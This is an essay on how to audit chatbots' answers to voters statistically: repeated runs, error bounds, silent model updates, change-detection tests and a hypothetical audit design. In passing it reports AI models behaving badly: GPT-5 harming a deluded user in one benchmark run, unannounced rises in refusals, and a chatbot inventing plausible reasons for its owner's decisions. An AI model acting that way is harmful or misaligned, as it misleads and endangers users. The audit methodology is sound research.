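A rare error can still matter if enough people ask the question. If 100,000 Arizonans ask how to return a mail ballot and the answer is wrong 1% of the time, about 1,000 of them get bad instructions. Auditors who grade answers by hand can't practically ask every question 300 times, so they have to choose a few where a mistake would do the most harm.

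Asking a question ten times can show that a chatbot sometimes answers it wrongly, but it is not enough to estimate precisely how often. If two of the ten answers are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 3% to 56%.

Auditors who repeat questions also have to be careful about what they count. If every question has a 14% chance of a wrong answer each time it is asked, eight runs will produce at least one error on about 70% of the questions. A headline saying the chatbot "got 70% of questions wrong" would be misleading, because that figure depends on the number of runs as well as on the chatbot. The share of all answers that were wrong would stay at about 14%, however many runs the auditor made.

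For rankings, the choice of questions usually matters more than the number of runs. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) ranked eight models by how consistently they identified the rules in a prompt. Each model had completed 3 to 22 prompts, two to five times each. Sarkar then ranked the models again on many random redraws of the prompts. The model in last place stayed there in 99% of the draws, but the top two each kept their position in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. An auditor with similar results could say which product did worst, but would need more prompts to say which did best.

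### When an audit finds no errors

An audit that finds no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If each of *n* independent answers has a probability *E* of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − *E*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *E* that makes this chance 5%. For small error rates it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 400 correct answers to 400 unrelated questions, the error rate could still be as high as 0.75%.

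If the 400 correct answers came from 50 questions with eight runs each, the bound is weaker. In the worst case, the chatbot gives the same answer to a question every time, so the repeats add no information and the bound is about 3/50, or 6%. The true bound lies between 0.75% and 6%. The auditor can't narrow that range from the results, because without any errors there is no variation from which to estimate *r*.

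Related questions have the same effect as repeats. If the 50 questions were ten questions with five wordings each, a chatbot that answered one wording correctly would probably answer the others correctly too. In the worst case, the audit would contain only ten independent observations, and a chatbot with an error rate of about 26% would still have a 5% chance of making no errors.

This applies to any error rate, not just zero. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models on a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. When he accounted for questions sharing a passage, the standard error was three times as large as when he treated every question as independent. On a mathematics test that repeats the same problems in several languages, it was 1.9 times as large.

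Election audits often reuse questions in this way. In the ISD audit of English and Spanish answers, the 900 ordinary answers in each language came from asking six models 15 basic questions about each of ten states. Models that struggled with provisional ballots in one state may well have struggled with them in others. The 900 answers are therefore weaker evidence of how the models handle voters' questions in general than answers to 900 unrelated questions would be.

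### Comparing answers under two conditions

Many audits aim to show that something about the user or the prompt changes the answer. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong answer about mail ballots in two of ten runs when the user claims to be a Democrat, and in six of ten when the user claims to be a Republican. If party made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this big about 17% of the time. With 30 runs for each party and the same error rates, the probability would fall below 1%.

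Comparing whole answers takes more care, because two runs rarely match exactly. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, measured how much a question-answering system's answers changed when it searched a larger collection of web pages. They asked 400 questions twice with the small collection and twice with the large one. Answers from different collections disagreed in meaning 21.1% of the time, but repeated answers from the same collection also disagreed 10.9% of the time. Ning and Li therefore attributed only the remaining 10.3 points to the larger collection. A twin control allows the same subtraction in a test with simulated users.

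Subtracting the rate of change within a collection matters even more if the auditor compares exact wording. In that comparison, 81.2% of the answers changed between collections, but 74.8% changed within the same collection. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, because many of the changed answers were wrong both times or went from wrong to right. An auditor who tracked accuracy alone would have missed most of the change.

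For longer answers, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, developed a test that compares two whole sets of answers without grading them. It works as follows:

1. The auditor collects *k* answers to the original prompt and *k* to the changed prompt.
2. A separate model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their lists.
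3. The auditor calculates the similarities among the original answers, and those between the original answers and the changed ones. The test statistic is the distance between these two distributions.
4. The auditor pools all 2*k* answers, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the distance, many times over. The *p*-value is the share of splits, counting the real one, that give a distance at least as large as the real one.

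If the change to the prompt had no effect, the labels "original" and "changed" are arbitrary, and the real split should look like any of the random ones. The method works whatever the shape of the distributions, and the random splits reuse the answers already collected.

It assumes that the two sets differ only in the prompt. Sending the two prompts in random order makes it unlikely that an update to the chatbot will be mistaken for an effect of party.

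The test also depends on the embedding. In Arizona, the difference between "five business days" and "five calendar days" could decide whether a ballot counts, but the embeddings of two answers that differ only in those words may be nearly identical. Embeddings may also differ because of a change in tone that makes no practical difference. Rauba and colleagues point out that a nonsignificant result means only that the test found no change in meaning by that measure of similarity.

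The test can also miss real changes. In a poster about the method, Rauba and colleagues tried it on eight older, mostly small models, using some changes that should have affected the answers and some that shouldn't. At a threshold that allowed false alarms in 5% of cases, it detected between 2% and 23% of the changes that should have mattered. Some of the weaker models may not have responded to those changes, so the test could do better on current chatbots. An auditor can check this by first trying the test on a change with a known effect.

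### A proposed protocol for repeated questions

Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, proposes a standard procedure for audits of the brands that models recommend. An auditor starts with a pilot of about ten runs per question, estimates the variance between questions and between runs, and uses the result to choose the number of runs for the main audit. The target is a reliability of 0.8, where

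reliability = *B* / (*B* + *W*/*k*)

An auditor needs to ask each question 4*W*/*B* times for its average score to reach a reliability of 0.8, where *W* is the variance between runs of the same question and *B* is the variance between questions. If *r*, the reliability of a single run, is 0.6, as in the earlier example, this comes to 2.7, so three runs would be enough to distinguish the questions a chatbot often gets wrong from those it usually gets right.

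The number of runs required depends heavily on the questions. Żatuchin reanalyzed data in which three models had answered 250 different questions about brands, and found that one or two runs of each were enough. For five versions of one question about Valentine's Day gifts, the reliability after five runs was only 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.52. The versions produced such similar numbers of brands that it was unclear from the data whether any number of runs would separate them.

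An earlier version of the protocol recommended fixed numbers of runs, from 5–7 for exploratory work to 15–20 for rigorous work. Żatuchin withdrew them after discovering that they were based on artificial data, which the analysis code had substituted for the real results. The pilot rule has better support. In a test planned in advance on three datasets from other researchers, Żatuchin used the first ten runs to predict reliability, and 37 of 39 predictions were within 0.05 of the measured value.

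An audit with high reliability can still miss a difference between two conditions. Żatuchin simulated asking one model the same question under two conditions and comparing how many brands the answers named. Even when the difference was large by the usual standards, a common rank test with five runs per condition detected it only 15% to 19% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 runs. With three runs per condition, that test can never give a significant result. Six answers can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even a perfect separation would occur by chance 10% of the time, counting both directions.

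The protocol assumes that the pilot resembles the main audit and that the model stays the same throughout. Żatuchin's check for changes during data collection covered only 36 minutes. All the data used to develop the protocol came from Żatuchin's research group and were about brands. Żatuchin is also affiliated with Rankfor.AI, which uses the protocol in a commercial product. The formula for the number of runs comes from standard measurement theory and should apply to voting questions too, but auditors would need their own pilot to estimate the values that go into it.

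## How long a finding lasts when the system changes without notice

An auditor who tests a chatbot in October and publishes in December may be describing a version that has since been replaced. Companies change their chatbots often, and some of these changes are silent updates, meaning that the company doesn't announce them or outsiders can't see them. If another team repeats the audit in January and gets a different error rate, readers have to decide whether the chatbot changed or the first audit was wrong.

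NewsGuard says that anyone who repeats its audit weeks or months later will probably get different answers, and it calls this "evidence of how chatbots evolve in real time" rather than a sign of a flawed audit. It says the answers differ because chatbots start to cite new fact-checks as these appear, companies adjust their models and safeguards, and answers depend on the user's subscription, location, language and past conversations. The objection is that nobody can ever check an audit's findings if the auditor hasn't saved the answers.

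NewsGuard is right that a failed replication doesn't prove an audit wrong, but a failed replication doesn't prove that the chatbot changed either. If the first team had misgraded a third of the answers, a later team would also get a different result. Differences between users already existed on the day of the audit, so they aren't changes in the chatbot. NewsGuard's list also leaves out chance, which can change an answer within minutes.

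Auditors can test whether new fact-checks may have changed a chatbot's answers by checking the dates of the articles it cites. If later answers cite articles published after the first test, the information available to the chatbot has clearly changed. Full Fact saw this happen when chatbots corrected themselves by citing its work. Auditors need the original answers, with their links and dates, to make this comparison.

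Once a chatbot has changed, outsiders can check only part of an earlier audit. If they have the complete answers, they can regrade them and find mistakes in the coding. To learn whether other users would have received similar answers, a second team has to ask the same questions in the same week. NewsGuard gives researchers newer false claims and prompts on request. Researchers can use these to test whether chatbots still repeat falsehoods, but not to check whether NewsGuard's figure of 35% for August 2025 was correct.

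### What can change between two tests

Several things can make an answer in January differ from one in October:

- The company can replace the model. In January 2026 Together AI, which sells access to other developers' models, redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one, according to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*.
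- It can change the system prompt. In 2025 altered prompts reached users of Grok on the social network X three times, and the company blamed rogue employees or a bad update.
- Its servers can mishandle or misroute requests. Faults at Anthropic in 2025 made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- Web searches can return different pages.
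- The facts can change. Arizona had at least nine declared candidates for governor when States United tested chatbots in early 2026, and more could still file.
- The date changes, and many providers put it in the hidden instructions.

An outdated list of candidates serves an Arizona voter poorly, whatever the cause. But if the list was right in January and went out of date in February, the auditor shouldn't report that the company made its chatbot worse.

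### The date in the hidden prompt

A chatbot needs today's date to tell a voter whether registration is still open, but the date also affects its arithmetic, which it shouldn't. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine openly available models the same tasks with every date in 2024, changing nothing else in the prompt.

| Task | Average gap between a model's best and worst dates | Largest gap for any model |
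|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 2.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Math problems | 7.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Writing code | 4.8 points | 7.3 points |

The effect was larger when the model had to write out its reasoning, because one changed word early on could lead to a different solution. A date that raised one model's score above its yearly average was about as likely to lower another model's score as to raise it.

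The gap between a year's best and worst days is larger than the difference an auditor would see between two ordinary days. For one model on one multiple-choice test, the standard deviation across dates was 0.78% of its average score. If that model answered 65% of questions correctly, its score would typically vary by about half a percentage point. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used only one date format and position in the prompt, so others might have larger or smaller effects.

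GPT-5.1, a commercial model, showed the same kind of variation. Its accuracy through the API varied by up to 4 points over one week in December 2025. Each test was run twice on each date, and the two scores always matched. An auditor who repeats questions only within one day can therefore get consistent results and still miss this variation.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend either removing the date from the prompt or using one fixed date and reporting it. This is possible only for people who run the model themselves, not for users of a chat interface, and a chatbot without the date would be a poor guide to election deadlines. Auditors of a consumer product can instead spread their questions over several days and record the date of every answer.

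### When a change in format looks like a lost ability

An early dispute over ChatGPT shows how easily auditors can misread a change. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Many readers took the results as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

One task in the study was to say whether a number was prime. All 500 numbers in the first version were primes, as the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out (TechTalks, *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities*, 2023). The March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "composite", so the score fell sharply although both were guessing. The decline disappeared when Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers. A later version of the study used 500 numbers of each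 kind.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou also asked for computer code, and less of it ran in June than in March. But *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be* notes that they checked only whether the code ran, not whether it did what they had asked for. The June version of GPT-4 had begun to add extra text around its code. That text stops a program from running if nobody removes it, but a person would have copied only the code.

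In AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behavior. Capability comes mainly from the expensive initial training, which companies don't repeat for an existing model. Later fine-tuning can change how the model responds to a particular prompt without removing that capability.

The change in behavior still matters to anyone who relies on the chatbot. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia, says that an application built on a model can start misbehaving when the model changes. A voter is also affected by what the chatbot writes, whatever else it could have written. But an auditor has to make sure that a lower score reflects worse answers and not a fault in the measurement. A script that searches for "October 5" will miss a correct answer that now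 reads "5 October". Reading some of the answers whenever a score changes suddenly would catch this.

### An update in the middle of an audit

Some updates arrive during an audit. In its second round, in January and February 2026, States United put voters' questions to the free version of ChatGPT without logging in, to Google's AI summaries in a private browser window, and to the same Google feature through an account with a history of browsing election-skeptic content. It hoped to find out from that account whether a user's history changes the answers.

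Around February 2, Google began replacing its written summaries with lists of links in the private window. The summaries had averaged about 225 words, and 55.6% of them mentioned the state's official election website. The new lists came with only nine words of text, so none included advice to visit that website, though the average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6.

States United collected all 79 answers from the skeptic account on February 2, 25 and 26, and every one was a list of links. Of the private-window answers from late January, 55.6% mentioned the official website, but none of the skeptic account's answers did. States United acknowledges that its data can't separate the effect of the account's history from that of Google's update. The update could explain the whole difference, since the private window changed in the same way.

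The paper compared the skeptic account's lists with the lists from the private window, so at least the format was the same. The sources were similar. The skeptic account received an average of 1.9 links to state government sites and 0.8 to mixed or unreliable sources, compared with 1.6 and 0.7 in the private window. This is some evidence that browsing history had little effect on the links, but it could still have affected the wording of a summary. Google briefly went back to showing summaries in the private window on dates including February 10–12 and 19. Nobody queried the skeptic account on those days, so it is unknown whether that account would have received summaries too.

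Alternating between the two conditions within each day would have prevented this problem. Let *a* be the effect of the account's history, and let *u*(*t*) be the effect of whatever version of the product Google is running on day *t*. The difference between the average results for the two conditions is then

*a* + (average *u* on the skeptic account's days) − (average *u* on the private window's days)

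If the auditors ask both accounts each question within a few minutes, in random order, each day has the same weight in both averages and the last two terms cancel. If they had spread the 79 skeptic answers evenly over ten days, with three of those days before the update, they would have had about 24 pairs of answers from before it and 55 from after. They could then have measured how the account's history affected summaries in the early pairs and lists in the later ones.

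Even with alternation, Google might have changed the format for signed-in users a week before everyone else, which would make the account seem to have caused that week's difference. The daily record would at least show the difference appearing and disappearing on particular dates, which would be unlikely if it were a lasting effect of browsing history.

States United also asked Google's AI why the format had changed. The reply mentioned accuracy, publishers' concerns and making AI search easier to monetize, and States United treated it as evidence of commercial pressure. The reply is weak evidence, and a statement from Google would have been better, because a chatbot may have no information about its owner's decisions and can still produce a plausible reason for them.

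The audit's other main result was a fall in factual errors. In the first round, in autumn 2025, 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained an error, and in the second round none did. Google's drop to zero is partly due to its new format, since a list of links contains almost no claims that could be wrong. That doesn't explain ChatGPT's improvement, which is also unlikely to be chance. The published percentages imply about 160 ChatGPT answers in the second round, and at the old rate about 13 of them would have contained errors.

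But the questions and states had changed as well. The first round covered six states and asked how to register and when the primary and general elections were. The second covered only Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania and added questions on subjects such as polling places and candidates. If the errors in the first round had all come from Nevada, North Carolina and Wisconsin, dropping those states would have brought the rate to zero even if ChatGPT had not improved. States United could show whether this happened by publishing the first-round error rates for the three remaining states. Some questions may also have become easier as the 2026 primaries approached and more websites listed the dates.

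### The same endpoint two months apart

Kirgis and colleagues compared ChatGPT's behavior toward a deluded user through the API and the chat interface. They also checked whether the API results had changed over time, by comparing their own from early October 2025 with a mid-August run of SpiralBench, the benchmark that supplied their opening messages. In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. In October, it showed more helpful behavior than harmful, by about the same margin. The API endpoint (the address developers send requests to) had the same name both times.

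This comparison used only 14 opening messages, and no single team ran both tests under one plan. Small differences in how the conversations were set up could have affected the result, but GPT-4o behaved about the same in both runs, which makes that explanation less likely. The size of the reversal also depends on the grader. GPT-5 graded both runs for this comparison, while the human graders of the October conversations found about 2.6 times as much helpful behavior as harmful behavior.

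The endpoint was named gpt-5-chat-latest, so developers had notice that the model behind it could change. The reversal therefore doesn't show that OpenAI altered a version it had promised to keep fixed. But an auditor who recorded only the endpoint's name could not tell the August model from the October one.

Some findings last, but an outsider can't tell in advance which ones will. GPT-4o's results stayed steady over the same two months, which suggests that Kirgis and colleagues are too pessimistic when they conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" if a company can deploy something different the next day.

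### Repeating a TikTok audit after three years

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tried to reproduce two earlier tests of how simulated users' actions affect TikTok's recommendations. The work took about nine person-months. One earlier team had published incomplete code, and the link to the other team's code didn't work. TikTok had changed its website and added more advertisements and live videos. It banned five of the researchers' new accounts toward the end of the test and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers couldn't run the audit.

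The main finding changed too. Following a creator influenced recommendations the most in the earlier audits, but by early 2025 watching a video for longer had the strongest effect. TikTok may have changed its algorithm, but the researchers found another possible explanation when they requested their accounts' data under EU privacy law. Most of the accounts' records lacked the likes and follows that the software had made through the website. If TikTok never registered those actions, they could hardly have influenced its recommendations.

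Mosnar and colleagues also could not tell how much of the change came from new videos. The original teams had not released the videos their accounts saw, so nobody could run the new analysis on the old recommendations. The videos shown to users in different countries also differed greatly by a strict measure of similarity, but much less by a looser one. When chatbot auditors publish an error rate without the answers behind it, later teams likewise cannot reanalyze the old answers.

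Missing material is also common in research on language models. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (2025), Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues tried to repeat 18 studies that used OpenAI's models and had published their code or data. Only five were complete enough to run. The team partly reproduced two of those and fully reproduced none. The other 13 attempts failed before a changed model could have made any difference. NewsGuard's explanation that chatbots evolve therefore can't be the default for every failed replication.

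### Detecting a change from outside

The simplest way to detect a silent update is to ask the same questions every day and watch for a jump in the error rate. Suppose an auditor asks 100 fixed questions once a day and finds errors in 14% of the answers, and two runs disagree on 9.6% of the questions. The 95% margin of error is then about 6 points for the difference between two days and about 2.3 points for the difference between two weekly averages. Because the questions stay the same, their difficulty cancels out. The auditor also has to follow individual questions, because an update that affects only answers about Arizona's signature rule would barely move the average.

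*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks chatbot refusals over time. Every two weeks, it asks GPT and DeepSeek models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, using a fixed version of each page so that the input never changes. The researchers found two changes that OpenAI had not announced. GPT-4.1 refused substantially more pages about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing pages about medication abortion in early September.

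Each round takes about ten days, so AI Watchman can't date a change precisely. It also follows 52 topic categories, and if a researcher tested each one at the 5% level, two or three would seem to change in every round by chance. The system detects written refusals by phrases such as "I can't repeat", which Dai and colleagues collected from each model's first round. If an update led a model to refuse in other words, the recorded refusal rate would fall even though the model was refusing just as often.

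Statistical tests can detect changes without grading anything. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two samples of answers to the same prompts by calculating

distance = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

where *p* and *p*′ are two answers from the first sample, *q* and *q*′ are two from the second, E is an average, and *k* counts the positions at which two answers have the same word fragment or character. Suppose that answers from the same month match at 30 positions on average, while answers from different months match at 22. The distance is 30 + 30 − 44, or 16. If nothing had changed, it would be close to zero. Random splits of the pooled answers, as in the test by Rauba and colleagues, show whether 16 could be chance.

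With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected altered models 77.4% of the time (the median across several kinds of alteration), at a false alarm rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from the versions Meta had released. Each test cost less than a dollar. An auditor can use the same method to check whether an API has changed over time, but only with answers saved before the change. *DiFR* (2025) describes a later test by Zhu and colleagues that needs just one answer per prompt from the API. It compares that answer with many from a copy of the model on the auditor's own computer, so it can't be used on a closed model such as GPT-5.

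Newer methods are cheap enough to run every hour. Some APIs report the probability of each likely next word, and these probabilities shift slightly after almost any change to a model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the probabilities for the first word fragment of the reply. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly testing would cost 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in openly available models. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two replied that they couldn't share details and two didn't answer.

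Tracking 19 OpenAI endpoints for a combined 6.9 years revealed no changes. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is still 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the reversal in GPT-5, because one of the tracked endpoints was a dated version, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and OpenAI promises not to make changes that affect the output of dated versions.

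In a 2026 paper, Chauvin and colleagues developed a way to detect changes to a model from its replies alone, without word probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, reported those probabilities. The method looks for short prompts to which a model at temperature zero sometimes starts its answer with one word and sometimes with another, because the two are almost equally likely. Even a tiny change to the model usually makes one word clearly more likely, and the other stops appearing.

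If an unchanged model is equally likely to start its reply with either of two words, three replies to one prompt will all start with the same word a quarter of the time, so a single prompt would give many false alarms. The chance of this happening on five such prompts at once is about 0.1%. Chauvin and colleagues ran a trial with up to five prompts per endpoint and three replies to each prompt per day, and found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One was Together AI's switch between Mistral models, which the company had listed in its public changelog.

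These figures give a rough idea of how long an API finding might last. The first study found 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, and the second found the equivalent of about 2.4. If changes come at random, an endpoint's chance of going two months without one is 87% at the lower rate and 67% at the higher. Over six months, the chances fall to 65% and 30%. But providers differ a good deal, and many changes may not affect the answers to voters' questions. One change the first study detected, for example, was probably a superficial one in how the software splits text into fragments.

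The tests show that something changed, but not what it was or whether it made the answers worse. They also monitor only the API, so they could miss a change like Google's switch from summaries to links. Auditors have to keep asking questions through the product itself to detect such changes.

### The case for continuous monitoring

In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue that researchers should build systems that question chatbots every day or week and keep all the answers. Metaxa is also one of the researchers behind AI Watchman. The paper's strongest argument is that nobody can ask a chatbot what it would have answered last month. A scholar who wants to know in 2027 whether chatbots discouraged people from voting in the 2026 midterms will have evidence only if somebody collected it at the time.

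A continuous record also makes single audits easier to interpret. With daily samples of Google's election answers, States United would have learned of the new format within a day and could have rescheduled its tests of the skeptic account. Such a record can also show when a change is temporary. Metaxa and Engler report that GPT-5's refusals on abortion returned to their previous level after a week, so an auditor who tested only in August and October would have missed the change. The Texas legislature was debating abortion medication at the time, but Metaxa and Engler say that such coincidences can't prove a causal link.

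The main obstacle to weekly monitoring is the number of answers it requires. Metaxa and Engler estimate that each prompt needs 15 to 25 repeats for a reliable result. An overall error rate requires fewer, but that many is reasonable for tracking single topics. With 400 prompts and 20 repeats, one chatbot would have to answer 8,000 questions a week. This would cost about $56 a week through the API at the 0.7 cents per request that Cen and colleagues paid OpenAI in 2024. Through the chat interface, it would take almost seven days of continuous testing at the 150 questions every three hours that Wang, Baumann and colleagues allowed themselves. People couldn't grade that many answers every week, so the monitor would have to rely on model graders, and an update to the grader could look like a change in the chatbot. Regrading a fixed set of old answers every week would show whether the grader had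 changed.

Companies can also obstruct the work. In September 2025 OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter. This made monitoring with one-word outputs impossible by that route, though OpenAI's own API still allowed it. Metaxa and Engler expect some companies to sue researchers, as social media companies have done, and want legislators to give auditors legal protection.

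## What a reliable outside audit would require

The audit described below is hypothetical, but most of its precautions come from tests of real products. A university team wants to find out how often a popular chatbot misinforms American voters about how to cast a ballot. The team has about a thousand hours for the work and no help from the provider.

### Choosing the questions and conditions

Before collecting any data, the team writes down what it wants to estimate, which is the share of the chatbot's answers that contain at least one factual error about how to vote. It counts only answers that the free version gives to people in Arizona, Georgia and Ohio who ask in English or Spanish from October 2 to October 15, 2028. The team therefore can't draw conclusions about paid accounts, other states or questions about candidates. It will report refusals separately because they aren't answers.

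The team also decides in advance how much weight each condition gets in the overall rate. Half of its questions will be in Spanish, but perhaps only a tenth of real voting questions are, so it gives the Spanish answers less weight. Only the provider knows the real share, so the team publishes its estimate and the result for each language.

The team collects several thousand questions from search suggestions, donated chat histories and county election offices. It draws 200 at random, giving common questions a higher chance of selection. It leaves out the name of the state wherever the original question did, so "How do I vote by mail?" needs a separate correct answer for each state. The team looks up the resulting 600 answers on official websites. A fluent speaker writes the Spanish versions, and another checks that they leave nothing out.

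The team asks its questions through the chat interface because the target quantity concerns people who use the chatbot. It uses the API only for a trial run, to find questions that graders can't mark consistently. Wang, Baumann and colleagues have released an open-source tool that automates chat interfaces, which would save the team some programming.

The team then tests all 12 combinations of two languages, three states and two types of account, so that it can separate the effect of language from that of location. One type of account is new and has memory turned off, while the other has memory turned on and a history of a dozen everyday conversations. Each account connects through a household internet line in its state, and a few residents repeat some of the questions at home as a check.

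### Collecting the answers

The team opens three identical accounts for each of the 12 combinations, 36 in all, and each account asks every question once. This gives three runs per combination, and the identical accounts also serve as twin controls. Each account asks about 14 questions a day, which would fit within the limit of about 25 daily messages that Mistral's free chatbot allowed.

All 36 accounts send the same question at the same time, each in a new chat. If the team doesn't have the equipment for that, it can send the questions within the same hour, switching between the conditions in random order. An update to the chatbot will then affect English and Spanish, or new and used accounts, about equally.

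To detect updates to the chatbot, the team asks a separate set of 20 questions every day in both languages, from two extra accounts in Arizona. The team can't reliably detect an update from the main questions because it asks each one on only one day. If errors in the daily set jumped on October 9, the team would report the results before and after that date separately.

The team saves the full text of every answer, along with its links, the time, the model name on the screen, any sign of a web search, and a screenshot. The screenshot preserves things that copied text would miss, such as sponsored cards. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) reports that OpenAI began showing these cards beneath ChatGPT's answers in August 2026, to users on its free and cheapest plans in 31 markets.

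### Grading, withholding questions and hearing the provider

Two people grade each answer independently, and a third settles disagreements. The graders don't know the type of account, the date or, if the team tests several products, which chatbot wrote the answer. Formatting can reveal which product wrote an answer, so the team strips the answers to plain text, as Wang, Baumann and colleagues did. The team has the links graded separately, since a voter may rely on them. Graders have to know the state and can't avoid seeing the language, so the team uses bilingual graders and gives each of them answers in both languages. That way, one strict grader can't make Spanish look worse.

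The team publishes 100 of the questions with their answers and keeps the other 100 unpublished for its next audit. If it published all 200, the provider could correct those answers without improving the chatbot in general, and the next audit would not detect the difference. Suppose the error rate was 14% on both halves in 2028, but in 2030 it is 4% on the published half and 12% on the unpublished half. The chatbot has improved a little on voting questions in general and a lot on the ones the provider could read.

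Withholding half the questions from publication has drawbacks. All 200 questions have passed through the provider's servers, so a company that identified the team's accounts could find the unpublished questions too. Readers also can't judge whether an unpublished question was fair. The team can deposit the full set with another university, which can check it in confidence. It can also publish the withheld half after using it a second time.

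Once collection ends, the team sends the provider the published questions that the chatbot got wrong, with the reasons each answer was marked wrong, and allows a week for a reply. The provider might point out that a court had moved a deadline, or that some of the accounts had been part of an experiment. The team corrects its own mistakes and publishes the reply, but the provider has no veto. If an unpublished question produced an error that could cause someone to lose their vote, the team should report that before the election too, even though it will then have to replace the question in the next round.

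For more formal audits of AI companies, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that auditors protect their criteria against gaming and give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions.

### What the audit costs

Asking 200 questions in two languages, in three states, on two types of account and in three runs produces 7,200 answers per chatbot. If the team keeps to the limit that Wang, Baumann and colleagues set themselves, 150 questions every three hours, this takes six days of continuous collection, or about ten hours a day over the two weeks.

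Labor is the larger expense. At an assumed three minutes per answer, grading every answer twice would take 720 hours, or 18 weeks of full-time work for one person. A long answer with many links could take much longer.

| Task | Amount | Computer time | People's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up correct answers, at 20 minutes each | 600 | – | 200 hours |
| Main collection | 7,200 answers | 144 hours | – |
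| Daily set | 560 answers | 11 hours | – |
| Grading the main answers twice | 14,400 grades | – | 720 hours |
| Grading the daily set twice | 1,120 grades | – | 56 hours |

The total is 976 hours of work, or about $29,000 at $30 an hour, not counting the cost of writing software, preparing the accounts and settling disagreements. A second chatbot would add only 776 hours, because the team could reuse the correct answers. Five chatbots would take 4,080 hours and cost about $122,000.

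A sample of 7,200 answers doesn't give a very precise overall error rate. If the chatbot is wrong 14% of the time and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.6, as in the earlier examples, the margin of error is about 3.8 points. Asking 400 different questions once each would give a margin of 3.4 points. The correlation is probably lower between states, because the correct answers differ, so the real margin may be somewhat smaller. The main reason to collect 7,200 answers is to compare languages, states and accounts within one audit, so a team that needs only one of those comparisons can collect far fewer.

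### What to cut first

To estimate an overall error rate, the team should cut the repeat runs first. It can ask 400 questions once each, assigning each at random to one combination of language, state and account, in proportion to real use. Grading would take only 40 hours, but the team would have too few Spanish answers to estimate the error rate for Spanish speakers precisely.

For a claim about language, the team can drop two states and one type of account, but should keep the matching questions and the three runs. The finding would apply only to the remaining state and type of account. If repeated answers get different grades on 9.6% of questions, the margin of error for the gap between languages would be about 2.5 points on those 200 questions. A claim about chat history needs the same number of answers, but the team keeps both types of account, with their twins, and drops a language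 instead.

| Claim | Cut first | Keep | Answers | Double grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often voters get a wrong answer | Repeat runs | Many different questions and a realistic mix of conditions | 400 | 40 hours |
| Spanish answers are worse than English ones | States and account types | Matching questions and repeat runs | 1,200 | 120 hours |
| Chat history changes the answers | States and languages | Identical accounts of each type | 1,200 | 120 hours |
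| One of five chatbots makes the fewest errors | Repeat runs, states, languages and account types | The same 200 questions for every chatbot, and blind grading | 1,000 | 100 hours |
| A chatbot sometimes gives a dangerous answer | Most of the questions | 59 runs of the ten questions where an error would do most harm | 590 | 59 hours |

The team can also save time on the second grading. One person could grade all 7,200 answers, and another could regrade the ones marked wrong and a random tenth of the rest, without knowing the first grades. If 14% of the answers were marked wrong, this would take about 440 hours instead of 720. The team could use the random tenth to estimate how many errors the first grader missed. If the second grader found 12 errors among those roughly 619 answers, the first had probably missed about 120 in all.

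Saving the raw answers costs almost nothing, so no team needs to skip it. If a team runs out of money after collecting the answers, someone else can grade them later.

### A reporting checklist

A reader should be able to find the following in any published audit:

- the target quantity in one sentence, and the weight given to each language, place and type of account
- where the questions came from, who translated them and how many remain unpublished
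- the access route, the subscription plan, the model name shown, and the memory and search settings
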